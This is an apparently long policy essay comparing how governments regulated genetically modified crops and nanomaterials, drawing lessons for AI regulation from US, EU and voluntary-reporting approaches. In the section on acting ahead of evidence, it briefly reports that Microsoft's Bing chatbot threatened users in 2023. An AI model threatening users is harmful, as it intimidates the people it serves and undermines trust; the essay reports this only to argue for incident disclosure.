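The EPA had the most awkward job, because it had to regulate some living organisms under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a law on chemicals. Manufacturers had to notify the agency before making a "new" substance. The EPA decided that a microbe was new if someone had deliberately combined genetic material from different genera, or groups of related species. The law also exempted small quantities used for research, but the EPA reasoned that a microbe released outdoors could not qualify because it might multiply into a large quantity.

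This was a sensible adaptation, but the EPA could not remove every exemption. The law did not allow it to require the same notice for noncommercial research. The EPA also planned to collect basic information on environmental releases that did not need full review, since it admitted it could not be sure it had chosen the right organisms to examine, but the law usually exempted small companies from this reporting.

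### Why crops became potential plant pests

The USDA's main legal power over engineered crops came from the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957. Congress had passed it to keep out insects, fungi, bacteria and other organisms that damage plants. An ordinary maize plant is none of these, so the department needed a way to connect engineered crops with pests.

It proposed to regulate an engineered organism if the donor of the new DNA, the recipient or the vector (the carrier used to insert the DNA) belonged to a group on its list of plant pests. It could also regulate anything else it had reason to believe was a pest. Anyone who wanted to import a listed organism, move it between states or release it outdoors would need a permit.

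The test covered many crops because plant scientists often used *Agrobacterium* as the vector. This soil bacterium causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Scientists remove the tumour-causing genes and use the bacterium to insert the genes they want. Since *Agrobacterium* is a plant pest, a crop made with it fell under the USDA's rules.

The USDA defended the test on safety grounds, arguing that cultures might be contaminated with plant diseases and that genetic alteration might create a new pest. That is plausible for some organisms, especially microbes, but a crop does not become dangerous merely because scientists used a disabled bacterium to make it. They could avoid the automatic test by shooting the same gene into the plant on tiny metal particles, provided none of the DNA came from a listed pest. The resulting crop might spread as a weed or harm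 useful insects just as easily. The list was a convenient way to establish legal authority but a poor guide to risk. The USDA tried to replace the test in 2020, but a court later annulled the new rule.

### The FDA's 1992 food policy

The FDA applied the product-based approach more consistently. In May 1992 it published a policy on foods from new plant varieties, whether conventionally bred or genetically engineered. The policy relied on two existing parts of food law. One bans the sale of food containing a harmful substance and allows the agency to act against it. The other requires food additives to be approved before sale, unless experts generally recognise them as safe.

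The agency presumed that added DNA was safe, since people eat DNA in almost all their food. It expected most proteins made by added genes to resemble proteins already in the diet, and these would not need approval as additives either. A new substance would need approval if it differed significantly from those in existing foods. The agency also told developers to check for raised levels of natural toxins, lost nutrients and new allergens. A gene from a peanut, for example, might introduce an allergen into a food where nobody would expect it.

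Most developers could therefore decide for themselves whether a crop needed approval. The FDA encouraged but did not require them to consult it first. It did not require a label just because a company had used genetic engineering, but it did if the food itself had changed in an important way. The White House office had suggested a stricter approach in 1986, when it wrote that each agency review would require a developer to demonstrate safety before selling a product.

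Charo defends the general approach of applying existing law to new products. American law requires advance approval for unfamiliar products with a high potential for injury, such as new drugs. For most familiar foods, it relies instead on withdrawal from the market. In Charo's view, an engineered food that is basically the same as an existing one should be regulated like other foods, while a truly novel one should go through a longer process.

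### What happened to the crops

Farmers adopted the first products quickly. According to USDA surveys, herbicide-tolerant varieties made up 17 per cent of the American soybean area in 1997, 68 per cent in 2001 and 94 per cent in 2014. Developers could petition the USDA to release a crop from its plant-pest rules, and by September 2013 the department had granted 96 petitions.

Existing law did not prevent a large industry from growing, but it was sometimes burdensome. Under its earlier rules, the USDA assessed each new engineered variety separately, even if it resembled one already approved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* (2023). For plants that met certain standards, however, developers could notify the department instead of seeking a full permit.

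Engineered animals were harder to regulate than engineered crops. The FDA had a system for veterinary drugs but none for altered animals. Charo says the agency took a long time to work out how to treat the inserted DNA as a drug and what tests to require. Mosquitoes engineered not to transmit dengue fever were harder still, because the alteration was meant to protect people rather than treat the mosquito, and the insects looked more like pests than livestock. The USDA and the FDA took a while to agree on how to share responsibility.

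A maize variety called StarLink exposed a different weakness. In 1998 the EPA approved it for animal feed but not for human food, because the agency could not rule out that its insecticidal protein would cause allergies. Farmers and grain handlers did not keep it separate from other maize. This came to light in September 2000, when campaigners reported finding StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Investigators did not confirm any allergic reactions, but regulators had approved the maize with a restriction that nobody reliably enforced.

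### Critics and defenders

Lawyers had criticised the framework from the start. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that Congress had designed the existing laws for finished products, not scientific research. This is a serious problem if the first release is an experiment, as it was with ice-minus. The framework brought some research under permits and guidelines, but the rules depended on who paid for the work, its purpose and which organism it used.

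The body responsible for keeping the agencies consistent was also weak. Hoffmann (1989) notes that the government had considered a board with powers to supervise and review, but created a committee that could only coordinate. The White House office had promised to watch for gaps, but the committee could not order an agency to fill one. Hoffmann also found that, with a few minor exceptions, the agencies issued no relevant new regulations between the 1984 proposal and the final framework.

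Public trust is another concern. The framework's designers wanted to protect health and the environment without holding back "an infant industry", and the White House announcement, kept by the Reagan Library, stressed the technology's economic promise. This might not have reassured citizens who already distrusted the companies. Thirty years later, the White House's *Improving Transparency and Ensuring Continued Safety in Biotechnology* still defended the system as effective, but acknowledged that its complexity could make it hard for the public to understand. *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (Barbero, Boling and colleagues, 2016) presented the government's proposed updates partly as a way to ensure public confidence. Congress also passed a law in 2016 requiring companies to disclose bioengineered food, which the FDA had declined to require in 1992.

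Defenders can reply that the feared harms to health did not appear. The 2016 National Academies review found no substantiated evidence that modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Besides using American regulators' records, it compared long-term disease patterns in the United States and Canada with those in Britain and western Europe, where people ate much less food from modified crops, and found no differences that it could attribute to the crops. This comparison could miss a small or slow effect, but it is useful evidence because thin monitoring by American agencies would not have hidden a large one.

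The review's environmental findings are less favorable to defenders. It found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had caused environmental problems, but weeds resistant to the herbicide glyphosate had become a major agricultural problem. Farmers had sprayed the same herbicide on tolerant crops year after year, and the weeds that survived had multiplied. Reviewing one product at a time is a poor way to catch such harm, because a regulator could have judged both the crop and the herbicide acceptable and still missed the damage caused by farmers using them together on millions of hectares.

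The absence of a health disaster is fairly strong evidence that the United States did not need a special law to sell these particular crops safely, but we can't infer from it how well the agencies would have handled a dangerous one. The FDA's consultations were voluntary, and the USDA's main test could miss a hazardous plant that contained no pest DNA.

### The same argument for AI

Charo sums up the American approach to biotechnology by saying that "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing." In the same episode, Daniel Kluttz, who leads a Microsoft programme that reviews sensitive uses of AI, made a similar point about that technology. He argued that what matters is who uses an AI system and in what field. A new version of something familiar may need little scrutiny, while a new kind of risk deserves a closer look. He thought some existing oversight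 regimes could apply to particular uses of AI, as they do in biotechnology.

This would let medical regulators judge an AI tool for diagnosis and financial regulators judge one for lending. They already understand the harms in their fields, and a dangerous diagnosis is just as bad for a patient when it comes from ordinary software. Microsoft has a commercial interest in avoiding broad rules on AI, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Kluttz also acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because AI applications are built on a general model. A weakness in that model could affect hospitals, banks and schools at once, with no single regulator responsible for fixing it. Fogleman's objection applies here too, since a company can use a powerful model in its own research before it has a product to sell.

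Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also emphasise how people use the technology, but they do not think existing institutions are good enough. Two of them had compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

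Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They would ask whether regulators could make testing faster and more efficient, for instance by doing more of it on computers, while some people would treat the trials as a fixed limit. Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability, but think that protecting the status quo for its own sake hinders progress.

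They also want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm when other defences fail. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning models and keeping them from people who would misuse them will not be enough. Building resilience demands more than applying old laws to new products, because governments would have to strengthen institutions before they knew exactly what would go wrong.

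The case for relying on existing law depends largely on whether the bottlenecks Kapoor and colleagues describe also slow down harm. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, which gives its regulator time to learn, but a criminal can use one without a regulator's approval or a reorganised workplace. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Their early tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

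## The case for a dedicated law before products reach the market

European governments wrote a new law for modified crops rather than fitting them into older ones. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC*, adopted in 1990 by national ministers in the Council of the European Communities, made it illegal to release a GMO into the environment without written consent. The law came about four years before the Community's first approvals for sale, which a Canadian government *Chronology* dates to 1994.

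The case for acting early rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. American food law relies largely on taking bad products off the market, but nobody can recall pollen that has already fertilised a wild plant. *The role of the precautionary principle*, a presentation on new gene technologies, argues that regulators face unknown unknowns as well as measurable risks, and that damage control "may completely fail" if something goes wrong.

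Supporters of this view also put the burden of proof on the developer. They argue that the company knows most about its crop and stands to profit from it, so it should pay for the studies, and the crop should stay off the market until the studies satisfy an official. Another complaint in the same presentation is that companies describe their plants as equivalent to conventional ones when discussing safety, but as inventions when applying for patents. A plant can be new enough to patent and still be harmless, so this argument is weaker than it looks, but it does suggest that regulators should check the claim of equivalence themselves.

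The last argument for a dedicated law concerns public consent. An American who wanted to know who had checked a modified maize plant might have had to look at pesticide law, food law and plant-pest law. Under a single law with a public procedure, citizens can see who makes the decision and object before it is made.

The 1990 directive also had a commercial purpose. Its preamble stated that differing national rules would obstruct trade. Once a company had consent in one country, it could sell in every country the directive covered.

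### How the two directives worked

A company with a new maize began with field trials, for which it sent the national authority a technical file on the plant, the site and its emergency plans. The authority had 90 days to answer. The directive called for a "step by step" approach, in which researchers reduced containment and enlarged the trials only if the previous step had gone well. The NIH had relaxed its rules for whole classes of experiment, whereas the European authorities examined organisms case by case.

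To sell the maize, the company applied to the authority of one member state. If that authority approved, the other governments had 60 days to object. If one objected and the governments could not agree, the Commission (the Community's executive) put a proposal to a committee of national representatives. The committee voted by qualified majority, a weighted vote well above half. If it did not approve the proposal, the ministers considered it. If they failed to act within three months, the rules required the Commission to adopt its proposal.

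The 2001 directive kept most of this procedure and made the precautionary principle an explicit part of the law's objective.

| | 1990 directive | 2001 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consent to sell | No limit stated | Ten years at most, then renewal |
| Monitoring after sale | Company must report new information about risks | Company must also follow a monitoring plan and publish nothing less than its results through the authorities |
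| Labels and tracing | Label as the consent specifies | Label must state that the product contains GMOs, and governments must ensure traceability at every stage |
| Public comment on sales | No general right | 30 days to comment on applications |
| Temporary national ban | Government needs "justifiable reasons" to suspect a risk | Government needs new information or a reassessment based on new science |

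Several of these provisions were meant to help regulators learn. Monitoring would show what happened in the fields, and at renewal the authorities could revise every condition of a consent. Even the 1990 directive let a national authority ask for simpler field trial procedures once it had enough experience with a type of organism. But the European Union let officials update only some of the 2001 directive's technical annexes by committee, and the list of techniques that made something a GMO was not among them. This became important when a 2018 court ruling applied the directive to gene-edited plants. The EU did not reform the rules for those plants until 2026.

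### The halt in approvals

The system worked for a few years, and the Community had authorised 18 GMOs for sale by October 1998, but authorisations then stopped. Some governments had already begun banning approved products in 1997. According to Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*, a set of Commission answers, 13 applications were still pending when the 2001 directive replaced the old one.

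In June 1999, EU governments explained their positions on GMOs in two statements, reproduced in the Danish parliamentary paper *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg urged the Commission to propose full rules on labelling and traceability, and said they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted those rules. Seven others, including Germany and Spain, said they would authorise only GMOs shown to have "no adverse effect on the environment and human health".

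The seven governments were asking for a much stricter standard than the directive's step-by-step approach. A company can show that a trial found no harm and then run a larger one, but it can never prove that no harm exists. A regulator who applied this standard literally could therefore never approve a product.

The halt had no formal legal basis. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters it would be a "de facto moratorium" but that ministers could not legally use that name, according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). The Commission replied that it had a clear legal obligation to keep processing applications, according to the trade news service BioWorld.

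The new directive did not end the halt either. In December 2000, just after the EU had agreed on it, Environment Commissioner Margot Wallström said governments wanted to see further proposals before they considered lifting the moratorium, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. The five governments that had led the halt were by then asking for rules on environmental liability as well as labelling and traceability, according to BioWorld. The Commission did not authorise another product until May 2004. In a statement carried by SeedQuest, the Commission said it was "only logical" to apply a system that the EU had spent four years making safe.

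### The WTO ruling and the opt-out

By then, the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, the European Community claimed in its defence that it had a legitimate right to admit GMOs only after a careful assessment of risks. It also denied that any moratorium existed.

The WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that there had been a general moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up. The WTO (2006) summary lists undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications at issue. The panel also found that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments, but it rejected many of the complainants' other claims. The Oakland Institute, a campaigning think tank, pointed out that the complainants had not challenged the European law itself.

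The ruling was about delay and missing assessments, though it is sometimes read as a verdict that the crops were safe. InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006) records that the panel saw no sign that governments lacked the evidence to assess the products they banned. That finding is more awkward for the precautionary side, because governments that could have done the assessments could not plead ignorance.

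Even before the ruling, the Commission had failed to get the bans lifted. In June 2005 it asked ministers to end eight of them, in five countries, but they voted against all eight proposals. Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005) notes that this was the first time ministers had reached a qualified majority against the Commission on GMOs. Commission answers published by EUbusiness later listed eight countries that had banned MON810, an insect-resistant maize. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser, found no scientific basis for any of the safeguard bans submitted to it.

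A 2015 EU directive lets governments block cultivation of a GM crop without claiming that it poses a risk. A government can ask the company to exclude its territory from the consent, or can restrict cultivation after the consent is granted. The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* lists the permitted grounds, which include land use, agricultural policy and social or economic effects. Nineteen member states had all or part of their territory removed from the consent for MON810.

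This was more honest than the safeguard bans, because a government that disliked industrial farming no longer had to present its objection as a safety concern. But it meant giving up a central promise of the 1990 directive, that one assessment would decide the matter for the whole market.

### One maize and its renewal

Sources differ on how many modified crops the EU has authorised for cultivation. biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework on biosafety* lists two, MON810 in 1998 and a potato with altered starch in 2010. *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004), a Commission memo reprinted by Times Higher Education, says that "some" of the first 18 approvals were for cultivation, so there were probably a few others early on. Farmers stopped growing the potato after 2011. Guerrero's *Spain* (2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, confirms that MON810 is now the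 only modified crop farmers may grow commercially in the EU.

The history of MON810 maize is the best test of whether time-limited consent produces learning. Monsanto applied for renewal in May 2007, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in June 2009. The Commission did not put a proposal to a vote until 2017, when national representatives twice failed to reach a qualified majority either way, leaving the decision to the Commission. *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* (Meunier, 2024), an article for the French monitoring group Inf'OGM, reports that when Meunier asked about the decision in October 2024, the Commission replied that it was still reflecting on the way forward.

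Meanwhile, farmers can go on planting, because the old consent continues until officials decide on the new one. This reasonably protects a company that applied on time, but it also lets officials put off a difficult decision indefinitely, which weakens the periodic review. Delay has had the opposite effect on two other maize varieties. Their developers applied in 1996 and 2001, EFSA supported both in 2005, and neither had an answer by late 2024. Farmers cannot grow them because neither has an earlier consent.

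Monitoring has worked better. The company has sent the Commission a report every year since 2005, and national experts read the reports closely. Anses, the French food safety agency, examined the 2024 report in its *Note d’appui scientifique et technique* (2026). For that report, 250 of the 652 Spanish farmers approached had answered a questionnaire. The company pools such answers over ten years to reach its target sample, and Anses objected that the older answers could mask a recent harmful effect.

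Anses was more concerned about teosinte, a wild relative of maize that grows as a weed in Spain. Researchers there have shown that it can cross with MON810 and that the hybrids make the insecticide. The hybrids could expose insects to it in unintended places, including the strips of ordinary maize that farmers plant to slow the spread of resistance. EFSA recommended in 2022 that the company track teosinte near its fields. The company declined, saying the weed was a general farming problem. The monitoring requirement had raised a specific, useful question about an effect in the field, but regulators could most easily have insisted on an answer at the renewal, which has never taken place.

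### Did the law build trust?

Europe's experience with GMOs suggests that an early law may not build trust. In June 1999, after more than seven years of compulsory assessment, twelve of the fifteen EU governments signed statements about the need to restore public confidence. They then got stricter assessment, monitoring and labels, and still voted in 2005 to keep the bans. Governments are an imperfect guide to what voters think, but these governments clearly did not believe the law had reassured the public.

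It is harder to show that the law caused the suspicion, though it might have. A special procedure and a compulsory label can look like a warning, and when national ministers ban what the EU's scientists have cleared, people may reasonably conclude that somebody is hiding something.

The main rival explanation is that food scandals turned Europeans against modified crops. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably infected people. Down To Earth linked the mood at the June 1999 ministers' meeting to "a number of food scares". The timing fits, since the first national bans came in 1997, a year after the BSE announcement and seven years after the directive. However, modified crops were also spreading quickly in America at the time, which gave Europeans a new reason to notice them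 regardless of BSE.

The US Department of Agriculture blamed campaigners. *USDA* (2021), an extract from a department report on the Genetic Literacy Project's advocacy site, describes two decades of "consistent fear mongering" and mostly negative attitudes among consumers. The department has an interest in this account because it promotes American farm exports, but campaigners certainly tried to turn people against genetically modified crops.

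Spain's experience suggests that the directive alone did not entrench suspicion of GM crops. Spanish farmers worked under the same European law as farmers in other member states, yet by 2013 they were growing MON810 on nearly a third of the country's maize area, according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013). It seems more likely that the scandals and campaigns created most of the distrust and that the law made it last. The procedure let every government formally object to each product and keep objecting however favourable the evidence was.

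### What Europe lost and what it kept

European farmers grew about 70,000 hectares of MON810 in 2024, almost all of it in Spain. That was up from 48,000 hectares in 2023 but about half the area Spain planted in 2013. Farmers worldwide planted 216 million hectares of modified crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, so Europe's share is around one hectare in 3,000.

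Monsanto announced in 2013 that it would seek no more approvals to grow new crops in Europe, which it called "effectively a conventional seed market". It withdrew six applications that year, according to the campaign site GMWatch, and Pioneer later withdrew two. Any estimate of the loss in euros depends on guesses about what farmers would have planted and consumers would have accepted.

Romanian farmers grew modified soybeans until their country joined the EU, which had not approved the crop. They could still legally plant MON810, a modified maize, but they stopped in 2015. *Romania Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (2025), another report for the US Department of Agriculture, attributes this mainly to the rules on separating, certifying and tracing crops.

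Defenders reply that Europe kept choices that other regions gave up. The Commission argued in 2004 that labels let farmers choose what to plant and consumers what to buy. The StarLink recall in the United States showed how hard it is to separate modified from ordinary grain once both are in the same supply chain. Europe also avoided the herbicide-tolerant crops behind much of America's trouble with resistant weeds. If MON810 turned out to have a serious fault, Spain could stop planting it without reorganising European agriculture.

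This is a real advantage, and close to what Collingridge meant by keeping options open. Europe can easily grow fewer modified crops, but growing more would require developers to return to a market they have left and governments to agree on approvals they have failed to agree on for decades. Shoppers also have an incomplete choice, because European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified grain. Europe has therefore avoided the environmental risks of growing these crops more than it has avoided using them.

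### Acting ahead of the evidence on AI

The best-developed argument for early AI law supports much lighter requirements than Europe imposed on seed companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to seventeen researchers, among them Bommasani and Narayanan, who wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy". The paper accepts that a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to delay limits on what developers may do with their systems, but argues that it is also a reason to hurry with rules that make developers record and disclose what they are doing.

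Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures, most of them duties on developers. Companies would have to register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, allow outside assessments, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. If the government used a crude measure such as training compute to decide who must register, some companies might have to fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues consider this burden negligible compared with the risks.

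Compulsion is needed because companies may not record or share evidence of their products' risks voluntarily. Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, although other researchers could have learned from one. Lawyers advise companies not to record dangers in documents that a court might later read. Casper and colleagues add that people have delayed action before by demanding more proof, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a little unfair to honest sceptics, since people can misuse a good principle to defend a bad cause, but it is still a reason to ask who controls the evidence that everyone is waiting for.

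The GMO record supports part of this argument. Annual monitoring of MON810 has continued for two decades and raised useful questions, while the consent system stalled. But Romanian farmers gave up a legal crop largely because of the paperwork. A leading AI company can afford far more compliance staff than a farm can, though a university or small start-up might not be able to.

Casper and colleagues also consider the objection that duties to inform will lead to heavier rules. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Europe's experience is less reassuring, because governments there kept their bans on MON810 after EFSA rejected the scientific case for them.

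Other writers take GMOs as a warning. Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms* (2019), subtitled *A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, opens by describing a technology that mostly American companies developed and that most scientists and policy elites considered safe. A few commentators feared it could cause a planet-wide catastrophe, and science fiction had used it for years in stories about hubris. The description would fit AI almost as well, except that far fewer experts would now call advanced AI safe. Even broad scientific confidence did not bring prompt decisions in Europe. EFSA had supported three varieties of maize for cultivation by 2009, and fifteen years later the Commission had not made a final decision on any of them.

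## The case for collecting information first

When companies began selling nanomaterials, many people in the field had just watched the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared it would turn against nanomaterials too. Governments could not easily write a strict law, because nobody could yet tell them which nanomaterials were harmful. Most decided to fund safety research, ask companies for data and adapt chemical law gradually as they learned more.

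The British environment department, Defra, planned one of the first schemes for gathering data on nanomaterials. It reasoned that there was so little evidence about the risks that it was hard to judge how far existing controls covered these materials or what further controls they might need (Defra, 2006).

There is a good case for collecting information before regulating nanomaterials, because the category covers a huge number of different substances. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, cites an estimate that single-walled carbon nanotubes alone, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, could come in up to 50,000 versions that differ in length, structure, coating and purity. Each might affect the body differently. A government that restricted all of them in 2004 might have blocked many harmless materials, and one that restricted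 only a few would have had to guess which were harmful. Compulsory safety tests might not have helped much either, since toxicologists were still working out whether their standard tests suited such small particles.

Collecting information also lets a government decide later how strictly to regulate. It can easily drop a request for data if the hazard turns out to be small, and the data should help justify stricter rules if the hazard turns out to be large. But this strategy works only if companies provide the data.

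### What the 2004 report asked for

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering set much of the agenda with a government-commissioned report in July 2004. They recommended research and limits on exposure. George Kimbrell, a lawyer for the campaign group Center for Food Safety, notes in *Governance of Nanotechnology and Nanomaterials* that the academies also wanted regulators to treat nanomaterials as new substances, because some might have "enhanced or different properties" compared with larger particles of the same chemical.

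Chemical laws have often set stricter requirements for new substances than for those already on the market. Regulators told substances apart by their molecules, so they treated silver nanoparticles as ordinary silver. If they had followed the academies' advice to treat nanoparticles as new substances, companies might have had to provide safety data before selling silver in this form.

The academies nevertheless supported a voluntary scheme. In their reply to Defra's consultation, they said the scheme must not delay the health and environmental research they had called for. They agreed that it should begin with free particles, meaning those not fixed inside a solid product.

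### The voluntary schemes

Defra ran its Voluntary Reporting Scheme for two years from September 2006, asking companies and university researchers to describe the physical properties and toxicity of their materials. According to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*, the minister, Lord Rooker, said it was critical that as many organisations as possible took part. The chairman of the industry's trade association welcomed the scheme.

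By October 2007 Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from universities. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that the government's advisers on hazardous substances wanted better guidance documents to attract more companies. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reports that the total was still nine the following May, and that Defra was helping to pay for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies. A later progress report gave 11 submissions, and Hansen and colleagues put the final total at 13. Denmark also tried a voluntary scheme, but Kimbrell says it produced too little information to need analysing.

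The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a bigger effort. It held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005 and launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Companies could join a basic programme and send what they already knew about their materials, or join an in-depth one and help plan and pay for new tests. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings to recruit participants.

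By the deadline in July 2008, 16 companies and associations had sent EPA data on 91 materials. By 8 December, 29 had sent data on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to the in-depth programme, and EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

EPA then compared the submissions with a commercial database of nanomaterials for sale and with a list of consumer products compiled by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. It estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. This figure is rough because the database did not separate commercial products from materials sold for research, and the list relied on manufacturers' claims.

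Coverage looks better if we count chemicals instead of individual materials, since companies can make one chemical in many sizes and shapes. EPA identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form and had received submissions on 28 of them, but for 13 of those 28, the submissions covered only research materials.

The submissions were also incomplete. Most companies described a material, its uses and the precautions their workers took, but very few included a study of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment. EPA had said it needed information on hazards and exposure to assess the risks, and many submissions contained neither.

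EPA still called the programme a success. It had learned a good deal about what companies were making, and had found several that needed to file legal notices for their carbon nanotubes or similar materials. *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (Environmental Defense Fund, 2009) disagreed. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Fund, had sat on an EPA advisory committee. He said the committee had told the agency more than three years earlier to begin developing compulsory measures as well, and he accused EPA of having "squandered precious time". The criticism seems fair, because speed was supposed to be the main advantage of a voluntary programme, yet EPA spent two and a half years setting it up.

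### Why companies stayed away

Companies gained little by taking part. Many were already selling their products, and Kimbrell argues that they had no reason to invite scrutiny from regulators and the public. He quotes George Burdock, a consultant who told an industry conference in 2009 that companies should do enough testing to show they were reasonably diligent, but warned, "Don't test yourself out of a product." The companies with the most worrying results had the least reason to volunteer, so even a popular scheme might have made the industry look safer than it was.

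American law gave companies another reason to stay quiet. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act at the time, EPA had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk before ordering a company to test it. But the agency often needed the test results to show that. Hansen and colleagues call this "a classic regulatory paradox". A company with no data on its product was therefore in a stronger legal position than one with mixed results.

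Some companies probably had more innocent reasons. The voluntary schemes took a fair amount of work, and a small company might have had nothing to report. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025), in *25 years of research and regulation*, say that many companies consider a standard study of inhaled particles unaffordable. Academic scientists do not make up for the missing studies, because they prefer new questions to the routine tests that regulators need.

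Confidentiality made the information less useful. Companies marked much of what they sent to EPA as confidential business information, so the agency could not publish it. Competitors making similar materials could not learn from the results, and outside scientists could not use them to check EPA's conclusions.

### The move to compulsory reporting

In January 2009, the same month EPA published its interim results, California's Department of Toxic Substances Control used an existing health law to require data from companies and laboratories working with carbon nanotubes. According to Kimbrell, they had a year to explain how they tested for nanotubes and what they knew about how the material spread in the environment.

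The French government proposed a national register in the same month, and it took effect in January 2013. Every year, any company that makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a substance in nanoparticle form must declare the substance's identity, quantity and use. The register gives officials a list of who handles a material if evidence of harm appears, though it was not designed to establish whether the material is dangerous.

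EPA took longer. Its *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review* (2015) justified a compulsory rule on the grounds that the agency's voluntary programme had covered only about 10 per cent of the nanomaterials that might be on sale. EPA expected 295 companies, about ten times as many as had volunteered, to file 1,823 reports in the first three years.

EPA published the final rule in January 2017 (eCFR, *Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*), and it took effect that August. Companies then had a year to report the materials they already made. They must normally report a new form at least 135 days before they start production. For each material, they must report how much they make, how they make it, what it is for, how many workers may be exposed to it and how much is released, along with any existing information about its effects on health and the environment.

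This is much better than the voluntary programme, but the rule has large gaps. A company has to report only what it knows or can reasonably find out, so it does not have to run tests. Companies with annual sales below $11 million are exempt, and they may include many of the start-ups that develop the newest materials. Each company also reports a given form of a material only once, whereas a French company has to update its figures every year. EPA considered periodic reports in 2015 but did not include them in the final rule.

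The European Union already had a stricter law for chemicals in general. Under REACH, which it adopted in 2006, companies must register a chemical and supply safety data before selling more than one tonne of it a year in the EU. It was unclear whether the law required separate data for the nanoscale form of a registered chemical. One group of carbon nanotube makers treated the tubes as new substances, while the other, which included the chemical companies Arkema and Bayer, treated them as graphite.

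The EU acted sooner on cosmetics, adopting a law in 2009 that required manufacturers to label nanomaterials in their products and provide a safety assessment. For chemicals in general, it revised the annexes to REACH in 2018, and since January 2020 companies have had to provide specific data on the nanoscale forms they register. Rasmussen and colleagues note that these data include a particle's shape, surface area and surface treatment, all of which can affect how it behaves in the body.

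The length of the delay depends on what we count as the first warning. Hansen and colleagues start in 1990, when scientists reported that particles of titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide 20 to 30 nanometres wide inflamed rats' lungs much more than larger ones did. The 2004 report is probably a fairer starting point, because in 1990 governments had barely begun to think of nanotechnology as an industry.

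| Place | Start of compulsory reporting | Years after the 1990 studies | Years after the 2004 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2009, for carbon nanotubes | 19 | 4½ |
| France | January 2013, yearly register | 23 | 8½ |
| United States | August 2017, one-time reports | 27 | 13 |
| European Union, then including Britain | January 2020, nano-specific data under REACH | 30 | 15½ |

Officials can ask a company what it makes and how much without knowing whether the product is dangerous, so missing science does not explain most of this delay. EPA found it hard to order new tests, but it already had the power to demand existing information and could have used that power in 2005 instead of planning a voluntary programme.

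Governments still regulated some nanomaterials in the meantime. In the United States, carbon nanotubes and some others counted as new chemicals, so companies had to notify EPA before making them. By the end of 2008 the agency had reviewed more than fifty notices. It allowed production but often required gloves and respirators, restricted uses or limited releases into the environment. It could not apply the same review to nanosilver, because silver was already on its list of existing chemicals.

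### What harm researchers have found

The best evidence of harm comes from animals that inhaled particles. A 1995 study found more malignant lung tumours in rats that had breathed very fine titanium dioxide for a long time. Largely because of that study, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health concluded in 2011 that workers should treat the material as a potential carcinogen.

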